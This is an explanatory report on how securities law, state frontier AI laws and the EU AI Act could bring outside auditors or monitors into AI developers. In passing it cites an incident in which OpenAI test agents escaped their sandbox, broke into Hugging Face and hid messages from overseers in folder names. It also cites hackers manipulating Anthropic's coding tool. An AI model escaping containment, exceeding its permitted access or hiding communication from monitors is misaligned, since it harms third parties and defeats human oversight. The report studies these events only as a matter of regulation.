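A chief executive's pledge can fall in between. After the first day of trading, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident in their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The pledge concerns the future and leaves the judgement to Anthropic, but it would be misleading if the company never meant to keep it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi had read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. An investor's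 lawyer could contrast the two. Anthropic would presumably answer that checking its own models carefully is different from slowing down alone while competitors race ahead.

Companies also get into trouble by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In July 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million because it had warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Anthropic seems to have avoided this mistake in at least one place, since NDTV Profit reports that the filing describes a 2025 incident in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulated Anthropic's coding tool.

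Facebook's settlement with the SEC did not bring in an outside reviewer, but its settlement with the FTC, announced the same day, did. A company that fully warns its investors about a danger has largely met its duty to them, even if it does nothing to reduce the danger. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk disclosures therefore make the company harder to sue.

### The SEC's AI-washing cases

"AI-washing" means exaggerating what a company's AI can do, or claiming to use AI that doesn't exist. The SEC's AI-washing cases are its closest precedents on AI, and none of its announcements of the cases below mentions an outside reviewer.

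| Defendant | Main allegation | Penalty or status | Outside reviewer announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (March 2024) | The investment adviser said its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but it lacked that capability | $225,000 | No |
| Global Predictions (March 2024) | The adviser falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser | $175,000 | No |
| Rimar Capital and two individuals (October 2024) | They raised money for an AI trading platform that did not exist as described | $310,000 in total | No |
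| Presto Automation (January 2025) | The listed company said its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but most orders still needed human help | No penalty, in view of its finances | No |
| Founder of Nate (April 2025) | He told investors that AI completed purchases in a shopping app, while contractors did the work by hand | SEC sued | No |
| Three supposed crypto platforms and four investment clubs (December 2025) | They took more than $14 million from people, using promises of AI-generated investment tips | SEC sued | No |

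The Nate case matters most for unlisted companies. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, had raised more than $42 million privately. The SEC alleged that he told investors the app ran on AI when its real automation rate was close to zero, and he also faced criminal charges. The SEC brought its case even though the investors were private and professional.

No reviewers appeared partly because most defendants were small firms or individuals, and some of the businesses had collapsed or were alleged shams, so there was little left to supervise. A case about safety against Anthropic or OpenAI would involve a large continuing business, so the SEC would have more reason to want an outside reviewer. It would also be harder to prove. The SEC could show that people in the Philippines were completing Nate's purchases, but a dispute about whether a safeguard was adequate would need expert evidence on both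 sides.

Boeing's case is a better guide to what a large company might face over safety. After a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that Boeing knew at the time that the flight-control software involved in the crash posed a continuing safety problem. A second MAX crashed the following March, bringing the deaths to 346. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million to settle the SEC's claim that they had misled investors, but the SEC did not require a consultant or a monitor.

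### How an SEC compliance consultant works

In a 2022 settlement with the SEC, three Charles Schwab companies agreed to hire an independent consultant and pay $187 million. The case involved an online service that used software to build clients' investment portfolios. Schwab told clients that it used a disciplined method to set the amount of cash in their portfolios, although its own data showed that the cash would leave them worse off in most market conditions.

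SEC staff can reject the company's choice of consultant, and the company normally promises not to give the consultant other work during the engagement or for two years afterwards. Schwab's consultant had to review the policies for the service's disclosures, advertising and marketing, and check whether the Schwab companies were following them.

The consultant then sends a report to the company and the SEC. Under the SEC's usual terms, the company must adopt the recommendations by a deadline unless it considers one unduly burdensome, impractical or inappropriate, in which case it must propose another way to reach the same goal. If the company and the consultant cannot agree, the consultant's decision normally binds the company. This gives the consultant more power than the Justice Department's monitors have.

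Finally, the company certifies in writing that it has done what it promised and supplies evidence, which SEC staff can question. But the consultant usually leaves after the review or one follow-up, so a developer could certify improved procedures and then retrain many of its models before anyone checked again.

For an AI developer, similar terms might require the consultant to trace each published safety claim to the test result behind it. The consultant could find out who approved the claim, whether that person saw the unfavourable results, and whether the company corrected the claim when a later model behaved differently. The consultant would see safety records, but only those relevant to what the company tells investors.

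### Tesla and oversight from inside

The SEC sometimes settles for stronger oversight inside the company instead of an outside reviewer. In August 2018 Elon Musk posted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private at $420 a share. The SEC alleged that he had not discussed key terms with any funding source. He and Tesla settled within days of the SEC's lawsuit, for $20 million each. Musk gave up the chairmanship for at least three years, and Tesla agreed to add two independent directors, create a committee of independent directors and supervise his communications with investors.

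The SEC also charged Tesla with lacking adequate disclosure controls, the procedures that get important information to the people who decide what to tell investors. Tesla had no system for checking whether Musk's posts were accurate or needed a formal filing.

The arrangement proved hard to enforce. In February 2019 Musk posted a production forecast that a Tesla lawyer had not cleared, and the SEC asked a judge to hold him in contempt. The two sides settled again that April and agreed on a more detailed list of subjects that needed advance approval. The SEC later complained to Tesla that two more posts had gone out without clearance. It had no outsider at Tesla to report these lapses, so it had to watch Musk's posts itself.

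Disclosure controls could matter a great deal after an AI incident. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not know about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack. The SEC brought a case on somewhat similar facts in 2021 against First American, a title insurance company. Its security staff had known for months about a flaw exposing more than 800 million document images, but the executives who made public statements about the flaw did not know that staff had already found it. First American paid about $488,000 and got no outside reviewer. In the SolarWinds case, the judge rejected a disclosure-controls claim because a few misjudged incidents did not prove that the whole system was deficient. A developer could use the same defence.

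### Class actions and money

In a securities class action, investors who bought shares during a certain period sue together, usually after bad news lowers the share price. Suits over what a company said about safety can bring large payouts. After an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in 2010, investors alleged that the company had misrepresented its safety record. A judge let the case go ahead, and Massey's new owner settled for $265 million.

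Members of a securities class action want compensation, and many have already sold their shares, so they have little reason to accept less money in exchange for years of outside review. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 also generally stops them from demanding the company's documents until they have defeated its motion to dismiss. Since many cases settle soon after that point, a class action may end without anyone outside the company seeing a safety test.

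### Derivative suits and Boeing's reforms

Derivative suits are more promising because shareholders sue directors or executives on behalf of the company. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for overseeing a critical risk, and they can also breach it by consciously ignoring warnings. Carelessness is not enough, so these claims are hard to win.

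Boeing's shareholders, who got further than most, used a Delaware right to inspect company records to obtain more than 44,000 documents before suing. In 2021 a judge let their claim proceed after finding it reasonable to infer that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss safety. The settlement later that year brought Boeing $237.5 million from its directors' insurers. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or safety oversight, keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate, publish safety reports, and create an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work on the regulator's behalf.

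None of these people was an independent monitor reporting to a court. About two years after the court approved the settlement, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The failure came from factory work, and board changes take time to affect that work, so the accident doesn't prove that the reforms were useless. A monitor with access to production records would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

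OpenAI's safety committee already gives it much of what Boeing's shareholders won, so shareholders who wanted more would have to ask for someone from outside the company. When Alphabet, Google's parent, settled derivative suits over its handling of sexual harassment in 2020, it set up an advisory council that included a retired federal judge and two outside lawyers. The council answered to no court or regulator, but a similar council of safety researchers would still give a frontier developer meaningful outside advice.

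Anthropic's listing has made it much easier for shareholders to sue if the company neglects its public purpose. Delaware normally requires shareholders who bring such a suit to own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough if that is less. At the offering price, 2 per cent of Anthropic would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million bought roughly 24,100 shares. A pension fund or a few wealthy critics could easily meet the $2 million threshold.

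A shareholder suit would be hard to win because courts readily defer to informed directors. In a derivative suit, shareholders must also usually show that at least half the board could not judge the claim impartially. According to The Tech Portal, a financially disinterested trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and those four would look more independent than most. Public investors also have little hope of changing the company by voting, because the founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters.

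### Would a disclosure reviewer test a model?

The SEC has at least once asked for a consultant who understood a technical model. AXA Rosenberg, a group of investment firms, used a computer model to manage its clients' money. In 2009 senior managers learned that a coding error had disabled an important part of the model's risk controls, and one of them told others to keep quiet about it. The error cost clients about $217 million. In 2011 the firms agreed to repay them, pay a $25 million penalty, and hire an independent consultant with expertise in quantitative investing. The consultant's main tasks, however, were to review disclosures and strengthen compliance.

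The same approach could work for AI. If a developer told investors that a model had refused 99 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, a consultant might have to rerun the test to check the figure. The SEC would need to require the rerun in the settlement and accept a consultant with the skills to do it. If the SEC went to court instead, it could seek remedies "appropriate or necessary for the benefit of investors". That wording more easily supports an order to describe the risks accurately than a limit on what the company may build.

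A consultant appointed on those terms would check whether the company had told the truth. If the model refused only 60 per cent of the requests and the company had said so, the consultant would have nothing to correct.

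## Which audits do the new state frontier AI laws require, and who enforces them?

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an independent audit, starting in 2028. The attorney general enforces the law in each state, mainly by suing for civil penalties, and none of the three laws mentions a monitor. In consumer and securities cases, the authorities have to show that a safety promise was misleading, but these laws prohibit a large developer from departing from its own published framework even if it misleads nobody. That prohibition already applies in California and will apply in New York from 2027 and in Illinois from 2028.

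### Duties in the three states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Other states used the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as a model. Its definitions recur almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

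| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | The same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates | The same | The same |
| What a large developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit report |
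| Risks from internal use of models | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Summary to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | Summary to the state's emergency management agency, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | Unlawful, unless reasonable and in good faith | The same | The same |
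| Breaking its own framework | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |

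A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must still report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law covers only large developers, so a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell would face no stated penalty for ignoring most of its legal duties.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents, and manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which should make a vague framework harder to defend in New York. A developer can weaken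 its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

All three laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's agents injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face.

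The attack might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents hid messages in folder names, and OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could dispute whether the agents were trying to deceive it, and how much catastrophic risk their behaviour showed.

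The reporting periods also start at different points. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident. Illinois gives it 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company whose on-call staff dismissed an alert, as OpenAI's did in June 2026, would therefore find it harder to argue in Illinois that the reporting period had not yet started.

### Illinois's independent audit

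Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, a few days before the Hugging Face attack, so its audit requirement was not a response to the attack. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirement a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in either state. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader move towards independent verification and away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

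From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to do so. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act. That section requires the company to write and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, and send summaries of internal risks to the state. It also bans misleading statements. The audit does not cover the 72-hour incident reports or the whistleblower protections, which are in other sections. The auditor can still examine how the company handles incidents, because the framework has to cover that.

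How much the audit reveals will depend heavily on how specific the developer's commitments are. If the developer commits in its framework to stopping a cyber test whenever an agent leaves its sandbox, the auditor can check the logs for escapes and see whether staff stopped the tests. If it commits only to responding appropriately, the auditor has much less to check. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether the company's danger thresholds are sensible or whether a model is safe to release.

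However, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has named senior people to take charge and given them enough power. This assessment could be the most valuable part of the report. OpenAI's account of July 2026 describes warnings that never reached the leaders responsible for incident response, and an auditor could find that weakness even under a loosely worded framework.

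#### Who can be the auditor

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show that it is competent, including that it has experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm that brings in specialists could qualify, as could a specialist evaluator that learns to conduct formal audits. AI safety evaluators have no settled standards of this kind, so the first auditors will probably have to develop much of the method themselves.

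Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so Anthropic could not hire an audit firm that owned its shares. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make any part of the fee depend on the result. The audit report must list everyone who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor managed them.

Even so, the developer chooses its auditor without the state's approval. The act does not require it to change auditors periodically, and does not expressly bar an auditor from selling the company other services. An auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has a commercial reason to be lenient. Illinois could argue that a large consulting contract is a financial interest, but the act does not define the term, so a firm could sign such a contract believing it was allowed. Federal prosecutors and the FTC avoid some of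 this problem by vetting the outsider first.

#### What the auditor can see and who gets the report

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those restrictions make sense for documents that describe how to steal or misuse a model, but they could make it hard for the auditor to compare thousands of log entries or to support a finding that the developer disputes.

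The act does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff, run tests or use the company's models. An auditor could argue that it needs test records and system logs, which are "materials" in the ordinary sense, but the text gives less support for a right to question engineers. Facebook's FTC order put its privacy assessor in a stronger position by requiring the company to disclose all material facts.

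The finished report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it redacted and why. It must keep the full report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years.

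The act expressly gives officials access only to a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general might need a subpoena or a lawsuit to see the rest, and the developer could contest either. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain an unredacted report sometimes, because the act exempts any in the state's possession from public-records requests.

#### After a bad finding

If the auditor finds material departures from the law, the report must describe and explain them and may recommend improvements. The act doesn't require the developer to adopt the recommendations or respond to them. An SEC compliance consultant's recommendations are usually harder for a company to ignore.

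The attorney general can use the report as evidence in a suit for penalties. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially" complied, but the penalty clause covers any failure to follow the framework, so a developer could pass its audit and still face a suit over a smaller breach. If the attorney general decides not to sue, a developer that receives a bad report and publishes it on time could face only embarrassment. That embarrassment might matter more than the penalty to a company seeking customers or investors.

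### How California and New York lost their audits

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction and any other appropriate relief, which could have included a monitor. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

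Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, tried again with the narrower SB 53. LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models* summarises a version from the summer of 2025 that still required annual audits by independent third parties. After the Assembly amended the bill on 5 September, the digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* listed frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections but did not mention audits, and the enacted law does not require them.

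The late changes also weakened enforcement. According to another California Legislature analysis, the changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, and kept developers' assessments of internal risks from the public. In place of the audit, a developer must only explain in its framework how it uses third parties and state in each model's report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used very few evaluators would not have to hire more.

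An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The developer would have published a summary of the audit and sent it to the state's homeland security division. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the amendment requires no third-party audit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

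New York kept an office that can write regulations, which California lacks. The office can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, including information after a serious incident. It would have a weaker legal case for restoring the audit, because hiring an auditor is more than a reporting requirement, and developers could point out that the legislature removed the audit.

### California's optional verifiers

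On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set up state supervision of AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can apply to become an "independent verification organisation" and what would cause it to lose that status. The agency must consider the auditor's technical expertise, risk assessment methods and independence from the companies it assesses, and must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

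Under SB 813, developers do not have to use one of these organisations or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish both minimum standards and more demanding safety standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Developers have a modest incentive to get an audit that follows one of the recognised standards. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer could use a clean audit to show that it had taken care. The audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

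The second bill, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. It requires a public registry by January 2029, where people can report misconduct by registered auditors, according to CalMatters. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering, though developers may still go without an audit. CIO Dive says the registry includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

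The two bills could matter more outside California's AI law than within it. SB 813's criteria are due by the day Illinois's audit duty begins, and Illinois auditors could use them where professional standards are lacking. A judge looking for a monitor could also start with California's approved organisations, though any that already sold audits to the company would have a conflict of interest.

### Could a breach lead to a monitor?

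Illinois requires audits of all large developers, even those that have done nothing wrong, while an authority can tailor a monitor's assignment to a particular failure. An annual auditor at OpenAI would review the whole framework, perhaps months after an incident. A monitor appointed after the Hugging Face attack could check the repaired test environment every week and report to the state if an alert went unanswered.

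None of the three laws expressly lets a court order a monitor. SB 53 mentions injunctions only as a way to protect whistleblowing employees from retaliation. The New York and Illinois laws let the attorney general seek only penalties. Agencies in those two states can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or for correcting false registration details too slowly.

Older laws may provide remedies that these acts lack. All three acts state that they do not limit remedies under existing law. California courts can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. If Bonta proved that a developer had broken SB 53, he could therefore seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law and ask for a monitor to check compliance. The developer would probably reply that the legislature considered court orders in SB 1047 but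 settled for penalties in SB 53. That is a fair point about the history, but it is hard to reconcile with a clause that expressly preserves other remedies.

New York's attorney general has a similar power over businesses that repeatedly or persistently act illegally. In November 2022, a judge relied on it to put the Trump Organization's finances under an independent monitor while the state's fraud case was pending. Repeated departures from a safety framework might justify a monitor, but one late incident report would not. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek injunctions under the state's consumer-fraud law if the breach also involved deceptive or unfair conduct.

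The new registration rules are less helpful for imposing a monitor. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the agency's costs. This resembles a licence, but neither act lets the agency refuse or withdraw registration because a model is unsafe. In 2012, New York's financial regulator threatened to revoke Standard Chartered's licence to operate in the state over the bank's transactions with Iran, and the bank soon agreed to pay $340 million and accept a monitor. New York's AI office belongs to the same department but cannot make a comparable threat.

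An attorney general could still ask for a monitor in a settlement, but the penalties under these laws are so small that a developer might prefer to pay them.

### What the maximum penalty means to a developer

A company that only just counts as large has annual revenue of $500 million. For that company, the maximum penalty for a first violation is:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, or about 17 and a half hours of sales.

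A later violation in New York or Illinois could cost a company $3 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.6 per cent, or a little over two days of sales. For the largest companies, the amount is trivial. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or $3 million every four and a half minutes.

The maximum penalty depends on the number of violations. If California proved that each of the 80 incidents in its complaint against OpenAI broke the company's framework, the maximum under SB 53 would be $80 million. The same 80 violations would carry a maximum of $238 million on New York's or Illinois's scale, which allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first. No court has decided how to count violations under these laws.

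The penalty for skipping the Illinois audit gives developers little reason to comply, because a thorough technical audit of a frontier developer might well cost more than the $1 million maximum for a first violation. Most large companies will probably comply anyway, since openly refusing would invite questions about what they were hiding.

### Enforcement so far

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force by December 2026, so New York and Illinois could not have sued under theirs. California's November suit against OpenAI relied on older laws and may end without a ruling on SB 53's penalties. Relying on the older laws makes sense because they let a judge order changes to OpenAI's tests, while SB 53 on its own allows only financial penalties.

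### The threat of federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a valid federal law displaces state law. The Trump administration has been trying to remove state AI laws since 11 December 2025, when the president signed Executive Order 14365. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

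An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Without a federal statute to rely on, the Justice Department can argue that a state's AI rules unlawfully burden commerce between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law on pork, most of which came from other states. The FTC offers another theory in its proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, that a state law gives way where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

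The litigation over Colorado's AI Act produced no ruling on these questions. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, but Colorado replaced the law with a weaker version in May 2026 before any court decided the cases. EPIC complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast. A federal lawsuit can evidently help change a state law without a judge finding it invalid, and legislators in Illinois may face similar pressure before the first audit.

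#### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can pre-empt these laws outright, but the Senate rejected a broad proposal to do so by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In March 2026, the White House published principles for a new attempt, asking Congress to displace state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have blocked states from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, it proposed a much stronger audit than Illinois's. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The audits and the freeze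 on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan are also behind the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those three areas cover nearly everything in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The wording does not make clear whether obligations in laws already passed would count as "new", especially an audit duty that has yet to begin.

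#### The arguments over a national rule

Supporters of pre-emption argue that dozens of different state laws would slow American companies and help their foreign competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned of "50 different state regulatory regimes" in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). A single federal regulator could also gather more technical expertise than 50 state agencies and handle classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Delay hurts supporters of pre-emption too, since each new state law gives Congress more to undo.

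The argument that state rules conflict is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, thresholds and list of framework subjects. A company could write one framework for all three states and meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if that law requires equivalent audits and incident reports. The largest difference among the three state laws is the audit requirement, and a developer would need only one audit a year.

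Opponents object mainly to removing state protections before Congress has provided equivalent ones. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, told AP that the White House's plan failed to hold AI companies accountable. States have also tried out different rules. Illinois took California's text and added the audit that California had dropped. The three-year freeze would have prevented Illinois from doing this.

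The November 2026 elections made a simple freeze on state AI laws much less likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and full control of six more state governments. They think states may move faster than Congress. The president can still veto a bill he considers too strict. On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act into a federal minimum, which would displace only less protective state laws.

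Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective. Illinois's audit happens half as often as the one in the June draft and gives the auditor fewer express rights, so it might be preempted even under a rule meant to protect strong state laws. The FRONTIER Act also preserves state laws that apply to businesses generally. California could therefore still ask a judge for a monitor in its case against OpenAI if SB 53 were preempted.

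## What outside inspection does European Union law allow?

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, choose its own experts to examine a frontier model and order the developer to give them as much access as its own employees have. None of the three American state laws on frontier AI gives an authority that power. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. By early December 2026 the Commission had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but it had not publicly announced an expert evaluation of any model.

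### The duties behind the Commission's powers

The Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it can do a wide range of tasks and other companies can build it into their products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

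The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must test such a model for weaknesses, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These risks include loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties.

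### From a suspected risk to an expert evaluation

Suppose researchers suspect that a model on sale in Europe can break into hospital networks and that the provider's safeguards don't work. They could take their evidence to the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, but the office can also act without one.

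The Commission would normally start by requesting information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can demand the provider's safety documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 then allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It can do so if the provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. Before an evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

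Next, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. It set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access can include:

- the model through an API, the connection that software uses to send it requests
- the model's source code and its weights, the numbers that training produces
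- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs
- every level of access that the provider's employees have

The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging what the evaluators do, so that it can't study the tests and prepare its model for them. METR accepted much weaker terms when it reviewed the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI decided which weeks METR could examine.

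The Commission can run the evaluation with its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can choose experts through a public call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The contract criterion could rule out much of the field, because METR signed an agreement with OpenAI in November 2026 and few other groups have tested frontier models without a contract with a developer. However, these ties do not automatically disqualify an expert under the regulation, so the Commission has some room to choose an experienced expert who has ties to a provider.

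The access power is broad, but it concerns a model. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interviewing employees or entering offices. In the hospital example, experts could test the safeguards by attacking them directly. They would find it harder to explain a failure like OpenAI's in June 2026, when on-call staff decided that a test could continue after an alert. The Commission could send the company written questions about that decision, but the experts would have no express right to question the people who made it. It is also unclear whether "infrastructure used for hosting" the model includes a software-installation service like Artifactory, through which OpenAI's agents escaped.

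### Measures, commitments and fines

If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it under Article 93. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores either request.

Under Article 93, the Commission may need to complete the expert evaluation before it can request better safeguards. The article lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. Recital 164, which SpringLex reproduces, supports a broader reading because it describes such requests as a way to enforce providers' obligations generally, but a recital can't override an article.

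The provider can try to end the matter sooner by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Such commitments are the most likely source of an independent monitor under the Act. A provider that wanted to keep its model on sale could offer to repair its test environment and pay an outside monitor to check the repairs and report to the Commission. The Act does not mention such a monitor, but the EU's competition authorities have long used monitoring trustees to check that companies keep their commitments.

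The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It applies to a provider that breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. On its 2024 revenue, Alphabet could be fined up to roughly $10.5 billion for refusing a European evaluation, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois, such as skipping the audit.

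The implementing regulation lets the Commission block a model from the market as an interim measure, before completing a full case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not include this power, so a provider might argue that the Commission gave itself more authority than the Act allows.

### How a provider can resist

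A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the provider's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the Act's criteria. The provider can also ask for more time if it explains why before the deadline.

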